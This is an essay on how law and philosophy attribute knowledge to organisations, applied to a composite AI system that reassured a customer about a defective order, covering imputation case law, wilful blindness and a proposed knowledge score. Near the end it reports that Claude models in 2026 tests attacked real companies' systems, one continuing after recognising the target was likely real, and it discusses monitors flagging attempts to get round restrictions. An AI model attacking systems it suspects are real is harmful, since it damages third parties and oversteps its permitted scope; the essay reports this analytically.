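A sceptic may object that AI components have no beliefs, so none of these accounts applies to them. One argument for this uses L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true. On his view, organisations have no beliefs because they have no feelings. They can still accept a claim, meaning they adopt a policy of using it as a premise. If language models have no feelings either, they too can at most accept claims.

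Gilbert and Pilchman reply that Cohen based his definition on individual people, so it may not apply to groups. It may not be right about people either, since a widow may feel that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead. Much of the discussion also still applies under Cohen's notion of acceptance, because a system that uses "the order is sound" as a premise will tell the customer so whether or not it feels anything.

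Another version of the objection concerns meaning. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that a group has thoughts of its own only if its states have "original" intentionality, meaning that they are about something in their own right rather than because people interpret them that way. The lamp switch that "knows" the lamp is dark has no such states. Even if a human committee has none, its members do. If language models do not, a system made of them may have no real beliefs at any level.

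This would damage some accounts more than others. The summative view, Lackey's account and Habgood-Coote's all depend on what the members believe or know, and Gilbert's requires members who can make commitments. List and Pettit's theorem is about patterns of assent and dissent, so it holds for three programs that print "yes" or "no". Bird's conditions refer to outputs, filters and uses, and in Povich's example a finding affects a decision without anyone being aware of it.

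Functionalists reply that a belief is whatever does the job of a belief, such as responding to evidence and guiding action. Habgood-Coote suggests one such account, on which a group believes what it is disposed to act on. By that standard, the supplier's system believed that order 402 had no known defects. Nagel thinks Google knows where Nagel had dinner at a conference, because its software recorded the search for a restaurant, the route there and a stay of about 90 minutes, and then adjusted its later responses. Probably no employee knew any of this. Nagel considers treating programs such as Google Maps as operative members of the company, but is unsure whether our usual ways of judging minds work for such a company.

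The functionalist reply requires testing how a system behaves. Feng and colleagues found that a model that can recall a fact may still not act on it. If a system calls an order defective when a customer asks about safety, but releases it when a warehouse asks for a delivery date, it has no settled belief about that order, even by functionalist standards. A system may therefore have beliefs about some matters and only scattered information about others.

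Others treat talk of a system's beliefs as a useful fiction, much as Quinton treated talk of group beliefs as metaphor. Someone who denies that the supplier's system believes anything can still say it "believes" the order is sound, and use this to predict that it will reassure the customer rather than arrange a replacement. Such talk can also identify a good source of information. Habgood-Coote imagines police who need the names of party guests and decide to question the rowing club because it "knows" who came.

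Saying that a system "knew" something is a risky shorthand for explaining a failure. "The system knew about the defect" could mean that a subagent had read the failed test result, that the records together implied the defect, or that the orchestrator would have reported it if asked. An incident report should state which of these was true, because an engineer can check each in the trace without deciding whether the system had beliefs.

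## How the law decides what a company knows

Many laws apply only to someone who acted "knowingly", so courts often have to decide whether a company knew something. To do this, they use imputation, a legal rule that treats one party's knowledge as another's, such as an employee's knowledge as the company's.

Judges developed these rules for people, so the first example is a version of order 402 without AI. A test clerk knows that batch 17 failed its safety test. A warehouse clerk knows that order 402 contains batch 17. A sales assistant who knows neither fact tells the customer that the order has no known defects. Suppose it is an offence to sell goods while knowing that they failed a safety test. Whether the company has committed it depends on which rule of imputation a court applies.

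### A single employee's knowledge

Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is liable for the wrongs of any employee or agent who was acting within the scope of employment and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is because a company can act only through people, and if it could disown what they did at work, the law could hardly apply to it. In American criminal cases, prosecutors must prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offence, including the required state of mind (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, 2026).

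Their example closely resembles order 402. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but it may have committed no crime, because neither employee knowingly lied. The company that sold order 402 would escape liability for the same reason. If the warehouse clerk had also seen the test result, the company would have known that the goods had failed, even if the clerk was its most junior employee and no manager knew.

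### The directing mind

English courts developed a narrower test, which looks only at the people who are the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), which the House of Lords decided, a supermarket's poster offered giant packets of washing powder for 2s. 11d. instead of 3s. 11d. When the cheaper packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones and did not tell the shop manager, who was responsible for the poster. The next morning the manager, unaware of the change, recorded that all special offers were in order without checking the shelf. A pensioner who had come for the offer then had to pay the full price.

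Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and it had taken all reasonable precautions itself. The Lords therefore had to decide whether the manager's carelessness was the company's own. Lord Reid held that it was not. In his view, the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers act as the company, while their subordinates carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. A board can delegate a function so fully that the delegate acts as the company, but Tesco's board kept control of its several hundred shops through inspectors, area controllers and regional directors.

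Lord Reid thought that Parliament had meant to convict only those at fault, and that convicting an employer who had done everything possible would not better protect the public. The decision was controversial. Less than six weeks later, according to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told MPs that it had not significantly affected the protection the law gave. An MP objected that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers".

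The directing mind test makes it hard to show that a large company knows anything about a particular order, since its directors rarely handle individual orders. Lord Reid denied that this favoured large firms over small shopkeepers, reasoning that prosecutors could charge the shop manager instead. That answer would not work for a composite AI system, because prosecutors cannot charge the component that made the mistake.

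The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, rejected the directing mind as a universal test in 1995. Justice Edelman describes the case, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission*, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). New Zealand law required investors to disclose a large shareholding as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's chief investment officer, Mr Koo, had acquired one, but the company argued that only its board's knowledge counted. Lord Hoffmann held that whose knowledge counts depends on the terms and purpose of the law in question. This law was meant to force immediate disclosure in fast-moving markets, and a company could have delayed disclosure by leaving its board uninformed, so Koo's knowledge counted as Meridian's.

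Under Meridian's rule, a company can know something for one legal purpose and not for another. If the law required it to tell a safety regulator promptly about failed tests, the test clerk's knowledge would probably be enough. If the law punished deliberate deception of customers, a court would probably look at the people responsible for what customers were told. In both cases, though, the court would still be looking for a person whose knowledge counts as the company's, and nobody knew that order 402 contained a failed batch.

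### Bank of New England

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, American courts have sometimes gone further and added up what different employees know. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough gave a teller at one branch two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single payment. The bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged it with wilfully failing to report, and also charged McDonough and two former head tellers. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted the other three.

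The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed, holding that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" given how the bank was organised. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what the people doing those parts know, and that otherwise a company could plead innocence because no single employee had put the information together.

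By this reasoning, the company in the example knew that order 402 contained a failed batch. But the judge's instruction concerned knowledge of the law that might be divided among employees. In each withdrawal, one teller took the cheques and handed over the cash, so knowledge of the facts was not divided. The case therefore supports combining a test result with a packing list less directly than its general language suggests.

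Aggregation may not have decided the case either. The jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, and the judge said it could do so if one employee had wilfully failed to report or if the bank as an organisation had shown flagrant indifference to its duties. A teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the First Circuit seems to have relied on Murphy's state of mind, and therefore on respondeat superior.

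Murphy's choice on one occasion does not easily explain 31 convictions, and the same jury acquitted her of helping the bank to break the law. Organisational indifference probably explains the verdict better. The bank had told its staff about the reporting rules in a memo, a manual and a discussion with an auditor, and employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reports. Still, the jury could not convict the bank on either route just because its employees held separate, innocent pieces of information.

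### Courts that refused to add

The D.C. Circuit had to decide in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010) whether such pieces could be enough by themselves. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling contaminated materials, under contracts that required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It was also working for firms with an interest in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". The jurors found against the company, which owed about $6.5 million in triple damages and penalties.

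The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act judgment. It pointed out that the instruction allowed the jury to find that the company acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Congress wrote the Act to punish fraud, which does not include a failure of communication.

The government relied on *Bank of New England*, but the D.C. Circuit distinguished it for two reasons. In the bank's case, the wrongful intent had to come from specific employees, whereas here the pooled information alone could establish the company's fault. Congress had also already dealt with companies that keep information in separate departments, by making the Act cover deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A properly instructed jury might still have found against the company, because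 some employees apparently knew about both the contract and the other work.

*Kojic*, the Australian case, involved two managers at one bank. Marija and Dragutin Kojic, who had experience in property development, paid about A$436,000 for a half share in land that a business associate's company was buying. The bank lent that company A$480,000 for the purchase and took a mortgage on the land that also secured the company's other debts. Mr Coombe, the Kojics' bank manager, knew that they expected a half share but did not know the terms of the mortgage. Mr Barnden, the company's bank manager, knew those terms and had heard that the Kojics were taking a half share. The two men never discussed it. The bank later took and sold the land.

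The trial judge added the managers' knowledge together, found that the bank had acted unconscionably and awarded the Kojics A$636,796. All three appeal judges reversed the decision. Chief Justice Allsop thought the claim failed even with the managers' knowledge combined. Neither man knew the decisive fact, that the Kojics had misunderstood the mortgage, and the bank could reasonably assume that their conveyancer had explained it. In epistemic logic, that fact was not even distributed knowledge between the two managers.

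Justice Edelman also rejected the principle of adding the managers' knowledge together. A company acts only through people, so he found it hard to see how the bank could act unconscionably when neither manager had. Aggregation would also make companies liable when they could have done little to prevent the harm. To be safe, they would have to question every employee about every transaction, and sometimes break other rules to do it, since companies often must keep information confidential between departments. Finally, the statute already had a rule about whose state of mind counts as a company's, although Justice Besanko doubted that this was an obstacle to aggregation.

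The Federal Court of Australia did not rule out aggregation altogether. Allsop suggested that, depending on the law being applied, a court might add one employee's information to another's if the first employee had "a duty and opportunity to communicate" it. Coombe and Barnden had no such duty. Besanko left the question open, so a later court would have to decide what kind of duty is needed and where it comes from.

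### Knowledge and intent

Courts combine employees' knowledge more readily than their intentions. One reason is that facts can be combined to establish further facts. If batch 17 failed and order 402 contains batch 17, the order contains a failed batch, no matter who knows each fact. Intentions do not combine in this way. If the test clerk intends to record a result, the warehouse clerk to pack an order and the sales assistant to answer a question, these do not add up to an intention to deceive the customer. Justice Devlin, a British judge, said in 1951 that two innocent states of mind cannot add up to a dishonest one.

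Adding up employees' knowledge is also less risky for defendants when the offence requires intent, because the prosecution still has to find a culpable purpose somewhere. Adding up intent would remove that protection and, as Nyquist and colleagues note, could make it easier to convict a company than a person of the same offence. Under the False Claims Act, the government does not have to prove intent to defraud, which helps explain why the D.C. Circuit refused to let it add up even knowledge.

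Some American courts explicitly distinguish between combining employees' knowledge and combining their intent. In 1990 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees, but noted that specific intent "cannot be aggregated similarly". Massachusetts courts allow prosecutors to add up employees' knowledge when an offence requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 a Massachusetts court relied on this rule in finding probable cause that a company had knowingly taken part in labour trafficking.

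The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, for knowingly and wilfully violating pipeline safety rules tested how far the doctrine extends. A prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider the actions of all the employees together. PG&E objected that no court had ever combined intent across employees. In 2015 the trial court refused to dismiss the charges. It held that the grand jury could consider whether employees had together known of a legal duty and disregarded it, and observed that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jurors to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". But in 2016 the court told the trial jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so.

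The 2015 ruling supports collective intent less strongly than it appears to, because it decided only whether to dismiss an indictment, and courts defer heavily to grand juries at that stage. It also relied on older cases about safety regulations, in which "wilful" could mean plain indifference to a known duty. The instruction to the trial jury is better evidence of what the court thought a conviction required.

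### The Justice Department's policy

The US Justice Department has since moved away from collective knowledge. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". Under guidelines issued that month, prosecutors should also not "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In December, Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche extended this approach to corporate crime in general, saying that prosecutors should normally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct the law can impute to it. Galeotti accepted that there might be exceptions.

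That policy was still in place when Nyquist and colleagues described it in March 2026. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that advises companies, and they welcome the policy but tell clients not to relax. It changes which cases federal prosecutors bring, but it leaves past court decisions in place and does not bind state prosecutors. A later administration could reverse it in time to prosecute conduct from this period. Prosecutors could also argue that a company kept its departments apart on purpose, in which case they would not need the doctrine.

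### When a program makes the contract

In all these cases some person knew each relevant fact. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that two programs had made before anyone knew about them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software whose programmer, Mr Boonen, had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, a very high price, whenever the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017, because Quoine had failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, the exchange closed other customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine then reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

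Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. The court therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted as B2C2's. It chose that of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output and the program could do only what he had set it to do. The court asked whether Boonen wrote the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and meaning to take advantage of that. It would also consider anything that he or the person running the program learned before the contract was made.

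The court refused to ask what two human traders would have agreed face to face, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them. It found that Boonen had not known of the buyers' mistake. In any case, the mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), the four judges in the majority held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

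This reasoning does not transfer easily to language models. Nobody programmed subagent 1 to write "one exception logged" about batch 17. It wrote those words after reading a record its developer had never seen, and a second run might have produced different wording. If a court looked only at what the developer knew, the supplier's company would almost never count as knowing anything its AI system found while running.

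*Quoine* is more useful when a person has a bad purpose. Suppose a manager wrote the instructions so that subagents would call failed tests "exceptions" and customers would not hear about them. The manager would not need to have known about batch 17, just as a programmer who designs software to exploit mistakes need not foresee each one. The same might be true of a manager who discovered the problem later and left the system running to benefit from it. But the court looked for one person with the relevant knowledge and did not combine what several people knew, so *Quoine* does not help when the facts are divided and nobody intended any harm.

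### Applying aggregation to AI components

A prosecutor investigating order 402 would first look for people. If a technician recorded the failed test and a warehouse worker packed batch 17, a court that accepts aggregation could add their knowledge together without considering the AI system at all. The harder case is one in which machines ran the test and packed the order, so that only the subagents ever had the two facts in context. Courts developed aggregation for employees, and extending it to components requires an argument like this:

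1. Each component obtained its fact while doing a task that the company had given it.
2. It had a duty to report the fact.
3. It was able to communicate the fact to a component that needed it.
4. It was working for the company's benefit.
5. A court should therefore treat the company as knowing the sum of these facts, as if employees had learned them.

The scope and benefit premises come from respondeat superior, and the other two from Allsop's suggestion in *Kojic*. They give different results for different parts of the system:

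| Premise | Subagent 1: batch 17 failed | Subagent 2: order 402 contains batch 17 | Memory store: supplier under suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of task | Met: its task was to check the test records | Met: its task was to check the order records | Not met: no component had read the note |
| Duty to report | Depends on its instructions | Depends on its instructions | Not met by any component, though whoever wrote the note may have had a duty |
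| Ability to communicate | Met: it sent the orchestrator a report | Met: it sent the orchestrator a report | Not met: a file cannot report anything until a component reads it |
| Benefit to the company | Met: it was helping to answer a customer | Met: it was helping to answer a customer | Not met: the note played no part in the work |

The benefit premise needs adjusting for a component, because for an employee it is partly about motive. A court could instead ask whether the component's task served the company's business, as answering customers clearly does. If a subagent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document, a court might well decide that the subagent was no longer working for the company, though the company could still be at fault for leaving the system open to attack.

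Most of the dispute would be about the duty to report. A subagent cannot owe a legal duty, so the nearest equivalent is its instructions. But if only the instructions mattered, a company could limit what it knows by asking its subagents for short reports. It would be better to ask what the company itself owed the customer. Nobody had asked Coombe for advice about the mortgage; Marija Kojic only told him about the investment and asked him to arrange a payment. The customer who ordered from the supplier, however, asked specifically about known defects, and the company chose to answer. It is reasonable to expect a company that answers such a question to bring together the test results and the contents of the order. This goes further than Allsop, who considered only duties between employees.

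Edelman's practical objection is weaker for AI components than for employees. A bank cannot question its whole staff before every transaction, but the supplier could have used a simple program to check each order's batches against the list of failed tests. His concern about confidentiality still applies. If a subagent found information about a defect while working on another customer's confidential records, it might not have been allowed to share that information, and a court should not treat the company as having known it.

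Aggregation might also extend across sessions. In a 1976 Australian case, which Edelman quotes in *Kojic*, Chief Justice Bray imagined an officer who learns one fact and then goes on holiday, while a replacement learns another. He thought it a fallacy to say that the company did not know both facts, and added that the replacement might well have a duty to find out the first. A new session of an AI system is rather like the replacement. If an earlier session saved a fact about batch 17 in a memory store, and the new session was supposed to load it, Bray's reasoning would support combining that fact with what the new session learns. His reasoning would give less support if software had deleted the fact between the sessions.

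Even if a court accepted every premise, the argument would show only that the company knew order 402 contained a failed batch. That might be enough under the imagined law against knowingly selling failed goods, if the court accepted the reasoning in *Bank of New England*. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would probably also require evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. If the offence required an intention to deceive, adding up what the components had read would not establish that intention.

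## What a system should have known

A company can be liable for a problem nobody in it knew about, if it should have found out or deliberately avoided finding out. Even if a court accepts that no employee or component knew order 402 contained a failed batch, it can still examine why the company used a system in which one subagent read the test results, another read the contents of the order, and nothing compared the two. The outcome then depends on what the system's designers suspected and how easily the company could have made the comparison.

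### Constructive knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness

A party can have constructive knowledge of something it never suspected if it ought to have found it out. If any careful supplier would have checked the batches in an order against the list of failed tests before reassuring a customer, a court can treat this supplier as knowing what the check would have shown.

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would act.

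Wilful blindness is closer still to actual knowledge, and courts often accept it as a substitute. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there was a high probability that a fact was true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer found no problem. The Court held that a jury could find on this evidence that the company was wilfully blind. The lawyer was in much the same position as the orchestrator, which reassured a customer because the report it received left out the decisive fact.

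Designers could build the system for order 402 in very different states of mind:

| Standard | What the designer thought and did |
|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | Separated the records to keep each context short, without considering that some defects appear only when someone compares them |
| Recklessness | Saw in testing that subagents often left failed batches out of their reports, and released the system without a safeguard |
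| Wilful blindness | Believed that the company was very probably shipping failed batches, and removed batch numbers from the reports so that nobody could confirm it |

All of these designers could produce the same trace for order 402. To tell them apart, an investigator would need test results, design documents and messages from before the sale.

Wilful blindness is harder to apply to designers than to people like the fryer company's managers, because designers rarely think about a particular order. Suppose a designer believes that 1 percent of orders contain a failed batch. Among 1,000 orders, at least one almost certainly does, so a designer who stops anyone from checking is wilfully blind to the fact that the company sells failed goods. But order 402 had only a 1 percent chance of being one of them, which is not a high probability. The doctrine may therefore apply to an offence that concerns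 the company's sales in general, but not to one that concerns a single sale.

A component's reasoning can resemble recklessness. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models attacked real companies' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm, but attacked anyway. A person who did this would probably be reckless, but a model is not an employee, so the usual rules of imputation do not attribute its state of mind to the company. The transcript would matter more as evidence against people who read it and then released the model without any safeguard.

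### Good and bad reasons for keeping facts apart

Separating components is often good practice, so it is weak evidence of a bad motive. A component cannot leak a customer's details if it never receives them. An agent that reads web pages may encounter instructions hidden by an attacker, and it can do less damage if it cannot access the company's databases. A checker that has not seen another component's reasoning is less likely to repeat that component's mistakes.

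| Reason for separation | What has to stay apart | What the system can still pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Other customers' names and orders | The batch number and its test result |
| Security | Database access and any component that reads outside text | An instruction to hold the order, from a fixed program that compares batches |
| Independent checking | One component's conclusion, until the checker has reached its own | Both conclusions, once the checker has finished |

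None of these reasons requires withholding the failed test from the component that answers the customer. A fixed program could compare batch numbers and return only "hold this order", which reveals nothing about anyone else. If the company knew of a cheap check like this and rejected it, its appeal to privacy would be less convincing.

Which information the separation blocks also matters. Suppose a designer lets "all tests passed" through to the sales agent but blocks reports of failures. The purpose can hardly be to protect confidential test data, because a pass is just as confidential as a failure.

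Timing can also reveal a motive. In an example from *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025), a regulator warns a financial firm that certain transaction patterns suggest attempts to evade sanctions. A compliance officer could search for those patterns in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit. Keeping to an audit schedule is normally harmless, but this instruction comes right after the warning and prevents the search that would test it.

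A good reason for keeping records separate may stop being enough. If the supplier separated its records for security and customers then began to complain about failed batches, it could no longer justify the separation by security alone. Banks that keep departments from sharing information usually give a compliance office access to both sides. An AI system could similarly include a component that reads all the records, can stop an order and never communicates with customers.

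### The German duty to organise information

German courts treat divided knowledge mainly as a question of how an organisation handles its information. In a 1996 decision about contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, said that an organisation must store information that organisations typically put on file, pass it on to members who will foreseeably need it, and look it up when a transaction gives reason to. If the organisation fails to do this, the court can treat it as knowing what it would otherwise have known.

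The aim is to give people who deal with organisations the same protection as people who deal with individuals. A sole trader who buys a car and learns that its true mileage is higher than the dashboard shows still knows this when selling it. A large dealership selling the same car should not be able to claim ignorance just because its buying department never told its sales department.

The duty has limits, since a sole trader also forgets things. Whether an organisation should have stored information depends on how likely the information seemed, when it was received, to matter later. The organisation has to keep important information for longer. It has to search its files only when it has a particular reason to and the effort is reasonable.

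For order 402, the failed test was plainly worth storing, and the supplier had stored it. Subagent 1 did not pass on the batch number, and no component looked up the supplier of batch 17, although the customer's question about defects gave a good reason to. A court applying the German rule would therefore probably treat the company as knowing about both the failed batch and the suspension. The earlier argument that treats components like employees did not cover the suspension, because no component had read the note, but under the German rule failing to read it is the breach.

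The duty also offers a standard for software that deletes or condenses memory. A process like Anthropic's "dreaming" may reasonably remove a customer's remark about the weather. But if it removed the record of a failed test while goods from that batch were still on sale, the company could not use the deletion as an excuse for not knowing about the failure.

German courts apply the rule mainly to contracts and similar dealings. In 2016 the same court refused to combine different employees' knowledge to show that a company had intentionally caused harm in an immoral way. It held that a responsible individual must have had the necessary knowledge and intent. Similarly, some American courts add up employees' knowledge but not their intent.

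### When a company's controls leave out too much

American courts disagree about when they may combine what different employees know. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay for the University of Chicago Law Review, Elliott argues that they should when a company's internal controls were too simple to take in the information the law required the company to act on.

Elliott rejects two alternatives. The first, combining employees' knowledge without limit, would punish innocent mistakes. A tax preparation company could be guilty of filing a false return because one employee filed it in good faith while another, who knew the figures were wrong, was off sick. The second, which some lawyers favour, would combine knowledge only when the company was wilfully blind. Elliott finds this contradictory because the employees already have the information, so the company would have to know exactly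 what it was doing wrong while also avoiding that knowledge.

The contradiction arises only if a company has a single mind. The records about order 402 can together imply a defect that no person or component has identified, while a manager who suspects it stops anyone from finding out. But Elliott is right that wilful blindness is hard to prove when it seems to come from a company's structure and no particular person chose to avoid the truth.

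Elliott's alternative comes from management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves. A company's operations produce far more information than its managers can use, so its rules reduce it to a few categories. A thermostat similarly reduces every possible temperature to "too hot" or "too cold", which is enough to control a heater. The rules fail when they discard a distinction the law requires the company to make. Adding up the employees' knowledge then shows that the company had the information it needed to obey the law but had not built controls that could use it.

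Subagent 1 reduced a failed safety test to "one exception logged". If the report format allowed nothing more specific, the format discarded the distinction that mattered to the customer, and Elliott's test would support adding the two facts together. If the company required subagents to name failed batches, and they normally did, a single lapse would not be enough to justify adding them. On Habgood-Coote's account of group knowledge, careless instructions can reduce what a company knows. Elliott's test gives companies a better incentive, because careless instructions make a court more likely to treat the company as knowing.

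The test is easiest to apply when a specific rule states what information a company must act on. For general offences such as fraud, Elliott suggests looking at other companies' practices, how often similar violations got past the company's controls, and how easily the company could have changed those controls. In the supplier's case, adding a required field for failed batch numbers would have taken a few minutes.

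Elliott's main example, *Bank of New England*, supports the argument less well than it seems to. According to the First Circuit, a single teller handled each withdrawal and paid out more than $10,000, so the ordinary reporting rule already applied. The essay instead describes a customer who divided transactions among several tellers.

### Perrier's measure

The German duty and Elliott's test both depend on how easily a company could have found something out. Perrier proposes to measure this. Building on the extended mind, the idea that a notebook can be part of a person's memory, Perrier treats a company's databases and AI models as part of its mind and gives each procedure for finding a fact a score between 0 and 1:

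score = 1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

T is the average time the procedure takes, and τ (tau) is a reference time that depends on the context. Retrieval error is the probability that the search misses or misidentifies the relevant records. Generation error is the probability that the model misstates them, and verification error is the probability that a final check gives the wrong result. The formula assumes that these errors are independent. A company's score for a fact is the highest score of any procedure available to the company. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which should depend on what is at stake.

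Suppose the supplier could have compared order 402's batches with the failed tests in 6 seconds, the reference time is 60 seconds, and the three errors are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. The time factor is 1/(1 + 6/60), or 0.909, and the reliability factor is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.903. The score is their product, 0.82. If the comparison took 60 seconds, the time factor would fall to 0.5 and the score to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, which Perrier uses in a simulation, the supplier would count as knowing about the defect if the comparison took 6 seconds, but not if it took 60.

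Perrier connects the score to legal standards as follows:

| Legal standard | Perrier's criterion |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure, and even a cautious estimate of its score reaches a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge | The best available procedure would have reached the threshold, but the company did not run it |
| Wilful blindness | A very cheap and accurate procedure existed, and the company deliberately avoided running it |
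| Recklessness | The company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that its score was dangerously low |
| Negligence | The company did not maintain systems that could establish enough of the facts that mattered legally |

As an example of wilful blindness, Perrier describes hiding records in a store that company-wide searches exclude. Under this scheme, the supplier had at most constructive knowledge of the defect when it answered the customer, because nobody had run the comparison.

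If the supplier removes the verification step, the formula's last factor disappears and the score rises from 0.82 to 0.85, even before counting any time saved. This happens because the formula lowers the score for a verifier's mistakes but doesn't raise it when the verifier catches mistakes from earlier steps.

If the supplier makes 1,000 comparisons without a verifier, the assumed errors give 931 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. A verifier that rejects 90 percent of the wrong answers and 3 percent of the correct ones would leave about 903 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, and the other 90 cases would need another look. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 6.9 percent to under 1 percent, even though the score would be lower. Perrier allows a directly measured joint error to replace the product when errors are not independent, but that would help only if the joint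 error measured how often an accepted answer was wrong.

The score also measures access to an answer, not whether a statement is true. The same search would establish whether order 402 contains a failed batch, so the statement that it does and the statement that it doesn't would both score 0.82, and the company would "know" both. Perrier makes this mistake in an example about a medical device whose failure rate should be below 0.05 percent. A well-tested procedure finds a rate of 0.1 percent, and Perrier concludes that the score is low and the claim of safety is therefore false. But the procedure is as fast and accurate as before and only its result has changed, so its score should still be high. A usable definition must also require that the statement is true and that the procedure would have shown it to be true.

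The choice of reference time, τ, can determine the outcome. Raising τ from a minute to an hour raises the score of the 60-second comparison from 0.45 to 0.89. An hour seems more reasonable for a customer who would happily wait until the next day for an answer about safety.

Perrier's simulation compared two imaginary companies searching 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company used a keyword search, and the other searched by meaning and had a language model check the results. The keyword search failed on two of the four tasks. On the other two it found every relevant document, but it scored only 0.62 and 0.63 because it took about 6 seconds, compared with 2 for the other company's search. These scores imply a reference time of 10 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the slower company did not count as knowing facts that it had correctly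 found, a result few courts would accept.

The measurements are more useful than the score because a court can weigh the time and the error rates separately. A court deciding whether the supplier should have known about batch 17 would benefit from evidence that a comparison would have taken 6 seconds, missed 5 percent of relevant records and cost almost nothing. A company that tests its search procedures in advance would also have a record of what it could have found, whether or not that record helps its defence.

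### What a monitor's flag establishes

A monitor's scores are part of a company's records, and they may concern facts that no other component has detected. Their value as evidence of what the company knew depends on what happens after the monitor produces them.

| What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The monitor stored a score below the alert threshold | The company had a record that it could have searched |
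| The monitor raised a flag, which the software only logged | The company's own rule had marked the exchange as worth attention |
| An employee read the flagged exchange | A person knew what the exchange contained |
| The employee confirmed the problem and told someone who could act | The company had actual knowledge on most legal tests |

The score of 0.7 for order 402 belongs in the first row. It could support a finding of constructive knowledge if a reasonable company would have investigated, which depends on what 0.7 meant.

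If the scores are calibrated, about 70 percent of exchanges with a score of 0.7 involve a real problem. An employee should check an exchange if the probability of a problem times the loss a check would prevent exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs $5 and would prevent a loss of $500, the right threshold is 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if a check costs 80 percent as much as the loss it prevents. Judge Learned Hand used the same reasoning in 1947 to define negligence in American law. With calibrated scores, the supplier's threshold would therefore be strong evidence of negligence.

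Many monitors are not calibrated, and their scores only rank exchanges by risk. Perhaps 2 percent of the supplier's exchanges with a score of 0.7 involved a real problem. The company could find out by checking a sample. If it never did, it had no good reason for choosing 0.8 or any other number.

False alarms also limit how much people can learn from a flag. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. Suppose the true rate is 0.01 percent, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these attempts but also flags 1 percent of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, it will raise 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. An employee who sees such a flag has a reason to look further but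 doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.01 percent, almost half the flags would be correct.

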